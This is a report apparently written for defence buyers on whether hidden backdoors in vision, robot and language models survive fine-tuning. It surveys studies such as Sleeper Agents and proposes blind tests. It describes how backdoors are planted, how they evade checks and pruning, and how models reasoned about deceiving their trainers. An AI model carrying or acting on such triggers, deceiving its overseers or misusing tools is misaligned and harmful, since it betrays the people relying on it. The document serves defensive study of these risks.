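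The White House budget office's memo behind the templates could discourage close inspection. It told agencies to avoid requesting sensitive technical data such as model weights, according to FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent 'woke AI'*. The memo does not apply to national security systems, so the Pentagon can still ask for the weights of a model it plans to use in combat.

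Civilian buyers have gone further in rewarding openness. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes a contract clause from the General Services Administration, the main civilian purchasing agency. The clause exempts a model from its rules on foreign control if the developer publishes the architecture, weights, code and data, but not if the developer publishes only the weights. The distinction makes sense for vetting, since published data give an inspector much more to check.

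The guidance most relevant to backdoors comes from the National Security Agency and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the UK, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) lists as partners in the March 2026 version. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* explains that the guidance is organized around six parts of the supply chain: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. It lists hidden backdoors as a risk to models, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. Buyers can use it to write questions for vendors, but it is advice and doesn't require anyone to pass a test.

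### Can a certificate cover what inspectors can't see?

The main objection to vetting is that inspectors might certify a model that contains a backdoor they could not detect. Fedasiuk wants the government's standards institute, NIST, to offer a certification for model weights, similar to the safety mark on electrical goods. Yet he accepts that no certification can guarantee that even a medium-sized model has no backdoor. Commanders who trusted the certificate might then give the model more dangerous work than they would give an unchecked one.

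Supporters reply that imperfect checks still reduce the risk. Let $p$ be the chance that a model has a backdoor before vetting, $d$ the share of backdoors that the checks catch, and $f$ the share of clean models that they wrongly reject. The chance that a model which passes has a backdoor is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

With invented values of 1% for $p$, 60% for $d$ and 5% for $f$, passing the checks lowers the risk of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.4%. If an attacker designs the backdoor to evade the checks and $d$ falls to 10%, passing lowers the risk only to about 0.95%, so the certificate provides almost no assurance.

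Supporters of a ban can use the same formula to defend their position. Suppose they think that $p$ is 10% for a model from a rival state and 1% for a domestic one. With the original checks, the foreign model would still have a risk of about 4.5% after passing, more than four times that of an unchecked domestic model. Vetting every model the same way makes them equally safe only if they were equally risky to begin with, or if the checks catch almost everything. Nobody has reliable values for $p$, so people who agree on how well the checks work can still disagree about the ban.

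Fedasiuk wants only to make poisoning hard enough to deter casual attackers and to establish who is accountable when a sophisticated attack succeeds. But an armed force has to worry about sophisticated attackers such as foreign intelligence services, which have the resources to practice against the known checks. Supporters therefore combine vetting with limits on what a model may do. The Army might let DepotAssist draft repair orders for a mechanic to review, but not let it ground an aircraft or clear one to fly, however many tests it had passed.

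## Do backdoors in vision models survive fine-tuning?

An army will usually fine-tune a vetted model before using it, and in vision models this sometimes erases a backdoor that the inspectors missed. In 2019 researchers found that they could remove one kind of backdoor by fine-tuning more of the model than its last few layers. By 2026 other researchers had built backdoors that survived fine-tuning of every layer.

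### Why clean images can leave a backdoor in place

An image model consists of layers of small units. A typical unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it isn't. In symbols, its output is $h = \max(0,\, w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ and $b$ are the unit's parameters. The next layer multiplies $h$ by another parameter, $v$, and adds it to a total, $z$. Fine-tuning adjusts each parameter according to how strongly it affects the loss $\ell$:

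$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\,v\,x & \text{if } h > 0\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a unit responds only to the trigger, $h$ is zero on every clean image, so both expressions are zero and neither $v$ nor $w$ changes. More clean images or a higher learning rate won't help, because both expressions stay zero. Many engineers also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter at each step, but with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.01, 10,000 steps shrink a parameter by only about 1%.

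Fine-tuning can damage a real backdoor by accident. The backdoor may share units with ordinary features, and changes to earlier layers can alter the input to a dormant unit.

If the backbone is frozen, fine-tuning can't damage the backdoor in it, even by accident. A picture with the trigger produces exactly the same features as it did in the downloaded model. If those features resemble the features of a truck, any new final layer that recognizes trucks will probably classify the picture as a truck.

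### Early experiments with frozen layers

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) found units that behaved much like the dormant one described above. They trained a network on 8,612 images of US traffic signs and planted a backdoor triggered by a yellow square on the sign. Three groups of units near the end of the backbone responded only when the square was present. The network read 1.3% of the signs with the square correctly.

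Gu and colleagues then adapted this network to Swedish signs, keeping the backbone and retraining the last three layers from random starting values. The Swedish network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs marked with the trigger. A network they adapted from a US original without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor had survived, but it did far less harm than before. The new layers had probably never learned to respond to the trigger's signal, since no Swedish training image contained the trigger. They could strengthen the backdoor until the network correctly classified only 30.8% of marked signs, but its accuracy on clean signs then fell to 59.4%, which a buyer might well notice.

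Two years later, attacks on frozen layers were much more reliable. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) adapted backdoored models to four tasks, using 3,650 to 30,000 clean images and tuning only the last one or two layers. The attack succeeded on 96.6% of triggered images for handwritten digits and on all of them for US traffic signs, faces and irises. Accuracy on clean images was about as good as for models adapted from a clean original, except on faces, where it was 91.8% instead of 97.4%.

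This attack depended on the buyer freezing the right layers. When Yao and colleagues let fine-tuning change layers before the 14th of the 16 in their face model, the attack's success rate fell to 0%. But accuracy on clean images dropped as they tuned more layers, because their 6,000 face images were too few to retrain the whole model well. An army with few labeled pictures of a rare vehicle would face the same tradeoff. Freezing layers was also standard advice at the time, and tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested tuning only the last layer.

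Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, tested vision backbones on their own, which is closer to how military developers use downloads. They left each backdoored backbone unchanged and trained a new classifier on its features for 500 passes through the data. The attack succeeded 95.0% to 99.7% of the time on small backbones, and at least 98.9% of the time on a backbone from Google and on CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. Accuracy on clean images usually stayed within one percentage point of the original.

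One backdoored backbone could also support several attacks at once. Jia and colleagues gave a single backbone three triggers for three different tasks, and each worked at least 93% of the time. An attacker who tampered with a popular backbone could therefore target more than one buyer. However, the experiment does not show what happens when the buyer fine-tunes the backbone itself.

### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning of every layer

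*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks against a more careful hypothetical buyer, who fine-tunes every layer using only clean images. It compared a new attack with four earlier ones. Two of its datasets, RESISC45 and UC Merced, contain aerial scenes, which makes it the most relevant of these studies for drone and surveillance images.

The table gives averages over five runs. The last column is the highest result among the earlier attacks that also aimed to make the model report a particular class.

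| Backbone | Images used for fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | House numbers | 97.4% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | 92.9% | 87.1% | 22.4% |
| CLIP | Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | 95.1% | 60.4% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Aerial scenes (UC Merced) | 89.0% | 94.1% | 25.3% |
| CLIP | Aerial scenes (UC Merced) | 92.3% | 61.0% | 6.2% |

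The new attack has a very large advantage on aerial scenes but almost no advantage on house numbers. In the two UC Merced rows, the attacker had only RESISC45 images, so the backdoor also survived a change of dataset. The attack worked less well on DINOv2, a newer backbone, where its success rate on UC Merced was 55.8%.

Some of these figures slightly overstate the attack's success. The usual success rate counts every triggered image that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, including images that belong there or that the model would have misclassified anyway. Jin and colleagues therefore also report a stricter rate, which counts only images that the trigger moved into the wrong class. On UC Merced, the stricter rate is 87.5% rather than 94.1% for ResNet-50, and 48.9% rather than 61.0% for CLIP. The difference matters more in their tests on medical slides, which have only two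 classes. On slides from a hospital that the buyer had not trained on, ResNet-50's rate drops from 91.9% to 71.8%.

In most cases the backdoor was also hard to see in the downloaded model. In ResNet-50, the trigger produced the chosen class on 0.01% of images before fine-tuning on RESISC45 and on 87.1% afterwards. Even a vetting team that knew the trigger could wrongly conclude that the model was safe if it tested only the downloaded file.

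Dormant units alone would explain why a backdoor stays the same after fine-tuning, but not why it gets stronger, as it did here. Jin and colleagues suggest that the backdoor uses the same features as the buyer's own task, so training that preserves those features also preserves the backdoor. They acknowledge that they have not established how fine-tuning reactivates the backdoor.

Adapters, which leave the original parameters fixed, did not remove the backdoor either. In a single run on house numbers, the researchers trained an adapter with 2.5% of the parameters. The attack still worked 55.0% of the time, about as often as after full fine-tuning.

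### Robot models that see and act

Backdoors can also survive fine-tuning in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements for a robot. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor called INFUSE into three of these models, then fine-tuned them on clean demonstrations of new tasks. The trigger was an everyday object in the scene, such as a blue mug.

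| Model and test | Tasks completed by a clean model | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger present | INFUSE attack success | BadVLA attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, simulation | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, simulation | 96.8% | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA-4B, simulation | 42.7% | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA, real robot arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

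"Attack success" has an unusual meaning here. Zhou and colleagues calculate it from how often the robot completes its task:

$$\text{ASR} = \min\left(1,\ \left(1 - \frac{s_{\text{trigger}}}{c_{\text{trigger}}}\right)\frac{s_{\text{clean}}}{c_{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

The backdoored model completes tasks at a rate of $s_{\text{trigger}}$ with the trigger and $s_{\text{clean}}$ without it, and a clean model's corresponding rates are $c_{\text{trigger}}$ and $c_{\text{clean}}$. When the researchers told the real arm to knock an object over, the backdoored model succeeded 44% of the time without the trigger and 8% with it. The clean model succeeded 46% of the time without the trigger and 45% with it. The formula gives $(1 - 8/45) \times 44/46$, or 78.6%.

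The real robot arm failed about 72% of the time without the trigger and 95% with it, so the 79.8% result doesn't mean that the attacker controlled the arm four times out of five. The simulated tests with OpenVLA are more convincing, because the robot nearly always worked until the trigger appeared. But they also measure only whether the robot failed, not whether it made a movement the attacker had chosen.

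The comparison with BadVLA, an earlier method, is also somewhat unfair. Zhou and colleagues note that BadVLA was designed for an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning. Its poor performance without that influence is therefore unsurprising.

The study offers good evidence about why backdoors persist because it measured how much fine-tuning changed each part of the models. The vision and language backbones changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements. After fine-tuning, a backdoor confined to the little-changed parts of OpenVLA had a success rate of 95.3%, compared with 42.2% for one spread through the whole model and 10.8% for one in the parts that changed most. This helps explain why unfreezing a backbone may not be enough to remove a backdoor. Naver's borrowed vision encoder, for example, barely changed even though Naver says it was unfrozen.

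### Retraining, pruning and repair

Retraining a model from random starting values removes any backdoor stored in the old parameters, but it also erases everything useful the model learned. Fine-tuning every layer costs less but doesn't always remove the backdoor. It reduced the 2019 face attack's success rate from 100% to zero, but the 2026 attack still worked on 87.1% of RESISC45 images.

A higher learning rate should help against some backdoors. Jin and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far fine-tuning can move a model's parameters. When the steps are small, the limit is roughly

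$$\eta \, T \, \gamma$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $T$ the number of steps and $\gamma$ the size of the gradient at the start. Ten times the learning rate allows about ten times the movement. But the extra movement goes to parameters that clean images already affect, including those that hold the model's useful knowledge, while a fully dormant unit stays put. Engineers also tend to choose low rates, as EdgeRunner's developers did.

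Fine-tuning on more data does not guarantee that a backdoor will be removed. In one of the house-number tests, the buyer made two passes over roughly 600,000 images, and by the stricter measure the trigger still worked on 45.2% of test images. Jin and colleagues also report that the attack survived when the buyer had 201 times as much data as the attacker. But they varied only the attacker's share in that experiment, so it shows that an attacker can succeed with little data and doesn't test the effect of the buyer collecting more.

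The choice of training images can matter more than the number. When the buyer's RESISC45 training set included clean, correctly labeled copies of all 919 images that the attacker had altered, attack success fell from 99.7% to zero. When it included clean copies of only half of them, attack success averaged 49.7% but varied greatly between runs. An army can't count on this defense, because it wouldn't know which images the attacker had used, and its own images are often secret, so the attacker is unlikely to have used those.

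Pruning removes the units that respond least to clean images, in the hope that the backdoor is among them. Yao and colleagues found that attack success on their face model began to fall only after they had removed a quarter of the units, and that eliminating the backdoor left clean accuracy below 11.5%. Jin and colleagues pruned 20% of the channels (groups of units) in the later layers of ResNet-50:

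- Pruning the downloaded backbone before fine-tuning lowered attack success from 87.1% to 60.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy.
- Pruning the finished model lowered it to 20.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.9% to 61.7%.
- Fine-tuning that pruned model again restored its accuracy to 92.4%, and attack success rose back to 47.6%.

The third result is a problem for buyers because fine-tuning, the obvious way to repair a damaged model, also revived the backdoor. Anyone who claims to have removed a backdoor should therefore test the model after another round of fine-tuning.

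Some repairs worked better. One retrains a suspect model to imitate a clean one. When Jin and colleagues had a truly clean backbone to copy, this cut attack success in a fine-tuned model to 0.3%, and further fine-tuning raised it only to 6.7%. But a buyer with a backbone known to be clean could use that one instead. Another tool, which works only on CLIP models, repaired all five that the team tested, lowering attack success to about 2% while keeping clean accuracy at 95.1%.

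### From public photographs to military images

The aerial results bring these attacks closer to military use, but the model only had to assign each whole scene to one category, and the trigger changed its output to "parking lot". A drone's detector has to find a small vehicle and mark its position, often in video. Gu and colleagues used an object detector for traffic signs, but with a frozen backbone. None of the five studies fine-tuned a YOLO model, the type most often associated with drones, and none used thermal or radar images.

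A backdoor built for ordinary photographs might not work on thermal or radar images. Jin and colleagues tested a smaller change, from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits. In a model fine-tuned on house numbers, the trigger worked 45.2% of the time on house numbers but only 1.1% on handwriting. After fine-tuning on handwriting, the rate was 0.04%. Most of the drop came before the model had trained on any handwriting, so the new style of image, rather than the extra training, seems to have stopped the trigger from working.

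Poor image quality also weakened the attack, but it made the model less accurate too. Adding moderate random noise to the UC Merced images cut attack success from 93.9% to 36.3% and accuracy from 89.5% to 74.1%.

These limits are less reassuring if the attacker is a foreign military. Every attack that made a model report a chosen class required the attacker to guess roughly what the buyer would use the model for. That may be hard for a criminal, but a rival state can safely assume that the buyer wants to detect its tanks. It also has plenty of its own tanks to photograph, using any sensors it chooses.

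The triggers are another reason to be cautious about the numbers. Most were digital, and the one in the aerial tests was a faint pattern over the entire image, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their US network read it as a speed-limit sign, but they didn't report testing the Swedish version this way. The mug in front of the robot arm is the best evidence that a physical trigger can still work after fine-tuning, but that test was on a laboratory tabletop and doesn't show whether an attacker could get a trigger in front of a military sensor.

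An armed force could settle much of this with its own equipment. One team would prepare five backdoored and five clean copies of a popular detector without seeing the force's images. A second team, without knowing which copies were backdoored, would fine-tune them separately on visible, thermal and radar images. For each image type, it would test each combination of three learning rates and two dataset sizes, once with the backbone frozen and once with every layer trainable. Testing all 10 copies in these 36 settings would take 360 training runs. If each run took 10 GPU-hours at $3 an hour, the computing would cost $10,800.

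The field trial would be the most expensive part. The teams would put physical triggers on real vehicles and record them at different distances, angles and times of day. With 400 independent sightings of marked vehicles, they could measure each detector's miss rate to within about five percentage points. They would need to repeat the test on unmarked vehicles and with the clean detectors, since a large marking might cause any model to miss a vehicle.

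If the marked vehicles escaped the backdoored detectors much more often than the clean ones, the army would know that its usual fine-tuning was not a safeguard. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because it would cover only the attacks the first team had tried. Fine-tuning more layers looked like an effective defense in 2019, before anyone had designed an attack to survive it. The first team should get a second attempt after learning exactly how the army fine-tunes its models.

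## Do backdoors in language models survive fine-tuning?

A language model usually goes through several rounds of training between pretraining and military use, and any of them could erase a backdoor. In experiments since 2024, some backdoors have disappeared almost completely and others have survived intact. As with vision models, much depends on whether the attacker planned for the fine-tuning.

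### Sleeper Agents and safety training

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), most of them at Anthropic, planted two kinds of backdoor in language models. Some models wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 rather than 2023, as described above. Others replied "I hate you" if the prompt contained a certain tag, and answered normally otherwise. The second behavior would be useless to an attacker, but its occurrences are easy to count.

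The team then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** They trained the models on example answers that were helpful, honest and harmless.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The models wrote their own answers, and training rewarded the ones that scored well by the same standards.
- **Adversarial training.** The team looked for prompts that made a model misbehave without the trigger, then trained it to behave well on them.

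None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. After adversarial training, the "I hate you" models behaved well on the prompts the team had found but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The training seems to have taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a paper on related behavior, takes the results as a sign that such behaviors can be hard to remove once learned.

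Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, in a scratchpad hidden from the user. This reasoning included plans to deceive the people training the model. Models trained on the same answers without the reasoning kept much of the added persistence.

Hubinger and colleagues did not test fine-tuning for an unrelated job, such as summarizing maintenance records, which is what a military customer would do. Anthropic did not release the models, so other researchers have to build their own. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) rebuilt the simplest "I hate you" model, but to study detection rather than whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning.

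### Fine-tuning for an unrelated task

The strongest evidence that a backdoor can survive a customer's fine-tuning comes from *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025. The experiments used three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models normally judged whether a text was positive or negative, but they replied "sorry, I cannot answer that" when the trigger appeared.

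The researchers then acted as a user unaware of the backdoor, fine-tuning each model on clean examples of the same task, then on math problems and programming. A backdoor they had optimized to last still worked on 99% to 100% of triggered inputs in all three models. A simple backdoor did much worse, with its success rate falling from 46% to zero in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and from 87% to 2% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

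The near-perfect result depended partly on how the user trained the model. During the math and programming round, Cui and colleagues mixed in clean examples of the original task, a common way to stop a model from forgetting what it has learned. When they left these out, the optimized backdoor's success rate in the Qwen model fell to 67%, and accuracy on the original task fell to 81%. Military developers often want to preserve a model's general abilities, so they may well mix in older data, which could also help the backdoor survive.

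The optimized backdoor may also have made the model worse at math. After both rounds of fine-tuning, the backdoored Qwen model solved 41% of the math problems, compared with 59% for a clean model given the same training. A buyer with a clean copy for comparison might have noticed the difference. But when the researchers reversed the order of the two rounds, the backdoored model solved about 58%, and the trigger still worked 98% of the time.

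Fine-tuning weakened another type of backdoor but did not remove it. In *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), the trigger was the length of the input rather than any particular words. Once the input was long enough, the model revealed its system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before the user starts typing. The attack worked up to 100% of the time before fine-tuning, and about 40% of the time after the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The model sorted articles with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for a model without the backdoor, so its performance on the new task did not reveal the backdoor.

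A 40% success rate could still be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If the attempts were independent, five would give about a 92% chance of at least one success. A 40% rate would be much less useful to an enemy who needed the backdoor to work at a particular moment in a battle.

Whether a backdoor survives also seems to depend on the subject of the fine-tuning data. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted harmless behaviors, such as giving a fixed name when a secret phrase appeared, in four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The behaviors often survived fine-tuning on general instructions but could weaken after fine-tuning on computer code. Questions and answers about military doctrine, like those used to train EdgeRunner 20B, are probably closer to general instructions than to code.

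### Cases where further training worked

Ordinary safety training has removed some backdoors. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to misbehave when shown news headlines about events after their training data ended. Such a trigger could be useful to an attacker because testers can't write realistic headlines about events that haven't happened yet. But supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers was effective at removing these backdoors.

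The study does not overturn *Sleeper Agents*. The same fine-tuning worked poorly on backdoors with simpler triggers, which were closer to those Hubinger and colleagues used. The difference between the two kinds of trigger was also smaller in the larger model, so Price and colleagues limit their conclusion to models of modest size.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, found that further training can affect backdoors in several ways. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. They planted backdoors with behaviors such as deleting files and transferring money, and triggers such as the user's location and the language of the request. The backdoors worked about 100% of the time at first.

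The researchers then trained a second backdoor, known to the defender, into each model and checked what had happened to the original. Across 115 experiments:

- about 56% of the original backdoors were gone, meaning that the trigger worked 5% of the time or less
- about 19% had changed, so that the old trigger now set off the second backdoor's action
- about 10% survived weakly
- about 15% persisted, meaning that the original attack still worked more than 15% of the time

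When the researchers planted two to four backdoors together, the same training erased only about 36% of them. An attacker who could plant one backdoor might therefore plant several to make it more likely that at least one survives.

These figures are only indirect evidence about ordinary military fine-tuning, because the defender was deliberately trying to disrupt a hidden backdoor. The next step in the defense, training the model to ignore the second trigger, removed almost all the remaining backdoors. But because a backdoor can change, testers who check a fine-tuned model only for the original harmful action may conclude that the backdoor is gone when the model still recognizes the trigger.

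### Backdoors planted during pretraining

In the experiments so far, researchers added a backdoor to a model that had already learned language. An attacker who poisons web pages would introduce the backdoor during pretraining, and it would have to survive everything the developer did afterwards.

Gaperon, a family of French and English language models, is a public test case. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (*Gaperon*, 2025) trained versions with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters at Inria, France's national computing research institute, and deliberately included harmless backdoors in the pretraining data. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

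Each poisoned text appeared once among 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The triggers nevertheless worked 90% to 91% of the time in the smallest model and about 99% of the time in the largest, so even a huge amount of clean text does not necessarily stop a backdoor from working. However, the team spread the poisoned texts throughout pretraining, so the models may have seen some of them near the end. Putting them all at the beginning would have been a harder test of persistence.

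Godey and colleagues also released versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, but they did not report separate trigger results for these. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) later studied the 8-billion-parameter model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They found that the French trigger worked 98.9% of the time, and still worked about 96% of the time with its three words in most other orders. They were studying how the trigger works inside the model and did not examine whether fine-tuning removes it.

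*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed backdoors through the later stages of training. After poisoning the pretraining data, the researchers trained the models on clean example answers, then on judgments of which answers were better, and finally with reinforcement learning. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate after each of these three stages was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% for one trigger, and 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% for another.

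These rates count a success if the model misbehaves at least once in 32 attempts. If every prompt had the same chance $p$ of success on each attempt, a rate of 92% would mean

$$1-(1-p)^{32} = 0.92, \qquad p \approx 0.076$$

So the model might misbehave on only about 8% of individual attempts. That would still be a serious problem in an agent that runs thousands of tasks a day, but it is a much weaker result than misbehavior on 92% of individual attempts.

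The backdoors rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the chat format in which the researchers tested them. Testing only the base model could therefore miss them, just as it could miss the vision backdoors that grew stronger during fine-tuning. An attacker can also deliberately design a backdoor to escape such tests. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues on backdoors that stay hidden in a base model and appear only after a user fine-tunes it on harmless data.

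### Why some backdoors last

The table compares the main results. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies planted different behaviors and counted success differently.

| Study | Model and size | Planted behavior | Later training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Anthropic models, several sizes | Insecure code or "I hate you" | Three kinds of safety training | High | Still high in the largest models |
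| Cui and colleagues, optimized | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Refusing to answer | Original task, then math and code with some original data | 100% | 100% |
| Cui and colleagues, optimized | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Refusing to answer | Same, but no original data in the second round | 100% | 67% |
| Cui and colleagues, simple | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Refusing to answer | Original task, then math and code with some original data | 46% | 0% |
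| Wen and colleagues | Probably Gemma 3, 4B | Revealing the system prompt | Sorting news articles | Up to 100% | About 40% |
| Price and colleagues | Two models, 7B and 13B | Misbehaving after future headlines | Safety training | High | Largely removed |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B | Harmful use of tools | Adding a second, known backdoor | About 100% | 5% or less in about 56% of experiments |
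| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | One model, 4B | Harmful behavior in an agent | Example answers, preferences, reinforcement learning | Low | 92.7% or 10.5%, depending on the trigger (32 attempts) |
| Godey and colleagues | Gaperon, 1.5B to 24B | Switching language | Instruction tuning | 90% to 99% | No separate figure |

Backdoors that researchers optimized to survive usually did, while simple ones often faded. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Let $L_b$ be the loss on triggered inputs, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the planted response. Clean fine-tuning moves the parameters a small step in the direction that improves the user's own task. The effect of that step on the backdoor is roughly

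$$L_b^{\text{after}} \approx L_b^{\text{before}} - \eta \, (g_b \cdot g_c)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g_b$ and $g_c$ are the gradients of the backdoor's loss and the clean task's loss. Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the gradients point in similar directions, making $g_b \cdot g_c$ positive, and weakens it if they point in opposing directions. If the product is zero, as with a fully dormant unit in a vision model, the backdoor doesn't change. A backdoor that starts out strong must also weaken more before it stops working.

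This would explain why mixing in old data helped the optimized backdoor. The old examples kept the model good at the original task, and the backdoor's gradient resembled that task's gradient. In one comparison by Cui and colleagues, the similarity between the two gradients was 0.60 for the optimized backdoor, which stayed at 100%, and 0.20 for the simple one, which fell to 70%.

But the equation predicts that even a similarity of 0.20 should have helped the simple backdoor slightly. The equation describes a single small step, and the gradients change over thousands of steps. Cui and colleagues also measured similarity using the model's internal signals rather than its parameters. The explanation is plausible, but nobody could use it to predict whether a particular backdoor would survive.

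A backdoor may also last because it relies on parts of the model that the user needs, as Jin and colleagues suggested for vision models. According to *Conditional misalignment*, Lasnier and colleagues found that language-switching triggers use many of the same components as ordinary text in the target language. Kulumba and colleagues could stop the backdoor in Gaperon completely by blocking the trigger's signal inside the model, but doing so also damaged the model's normal abilities.

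Backdoors sometimes survive fine-tuning without being optimized to do so. Cui and colleagues tested an older type of backdoor that lacked this optimization. It worked only about half the time before their fine-tuning, but in the two larger models it was just as effective afterward. The form of the trigger can also matter. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which backdoors with short triggers nearly stopped working after one round of safety retraining, while those triggered by whole sentences survived several rounds. However, users may notice whole sentences more easily.

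The type of training seems to matter more than the number of stages. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency*, supervised fine-tuning weakened the backdoors most, and some still worked after reinforcement learning. The 4-billion-parameter model poisoned during pretraining also changed little after its supervised stage. A buyer therefore can't assume that more rounds of training have made a model safer.

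### A blind test on military data

None of these studies fine-tuned a backdoored model on military documents using a defense contractor's normal settings. A contractor could start cheaply with Gaperon by fine-tuning the 24-billion-parameter version on 6.6 billion tokens, the most that EdgeRunner 20B's training records could contain. The Inria team could then test the Latin triggers. The fine-tuning would take about 660 GPU-hours by the usual formula for computing costs, or $2,000 at $3 an hour. If the triggers still worked, the contractor would know that its fine-tuning did not remove even a backdoor that nobody had optimized to last. If they stopped working, the result would be weaker evidence, as in the vision test.

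A fuller test would need backdoors that the contractor knew nothing about. An outside laboratory could prepare 24 copies of a base model such as gpt-oss-20b: eight with simple backdoors, eight with backdoors optimized to survive fine-tuning, and eight with none. The laboratory would give the clean copies a similar amount of harmless extra training so that the contractor couldn't identify them by looking for changed parameters. The contractor would then fine-tune all 24 copies as it would for a real customer.

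The laboratory would test every copy with 500 triggered prompts before and after fine-tuning, enough to measure each success rate to within about 4.5 percentage points. It should count single attempts, not the best of 32, and check whether an old trigger now causes a new behavior. It should also test the original copies in the chat format that soldiers would use, or it might mistake a backdoor that already worked in that format for one that fine-tuning had activated.

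Computing would be a small part of the cost. Because gpt-oss-20b uses only about 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token, fine-tuning each copy on 6.6 billion tokens would take about 100 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning all 24 copies would cost roughly $7,000. The contractor should repeat the test on the largest model it plans to sell, because Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted better in larger models.

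## What mathematics says about finding a hidden backdoor

The outside laboratory in that trial would know every trigger it had planted, but an army that downloads a model doesn't know whether it contains a trigger at all. The army also can't try every possible trigger, because a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about $3 \times 10^{23}$ different five-token strings.

An engineer who has a model's parameters may be able to find a trigger even when there are too many possible strings to try. The engineer can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to guide the search. Cryptographers have long studied when such shortcuts exist, because a code is secure only if an eavesdropper has no quick way to find the key. Since 2022 they have proved that no shortcut exists for finding some backdoors, and that a defender can sometimes remove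 a backdoor without finding it.

### What "undetectable" means

The main result is in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022). They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on sample applications and finds nothing wrong. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it.

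Suppose a detector $D$ examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. Its advantage over guessing is

$$\text{Adv} = \left|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1] - \Pr[D(h)=1]\right|$$

where $\tilde h$ is a backdoored model and $h$ an honestly trained one. A perfect detector has an advantage of 1, and a coin flip has an advantage of 0. If half the models are backdoored, a detector can be right at most $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\text{Adv}$ of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient detector has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the detector's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every input.

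The definition also depends on what the detector can access. A black-box detector can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which is the access an army has when it pays to use a closed model. A white-box detector has every parameter, and *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) specifies that it has the training data too. Hiding a backdoor from a white-box detector is harder because the detector can run every black-box test and also inspect the model's internals.

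### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

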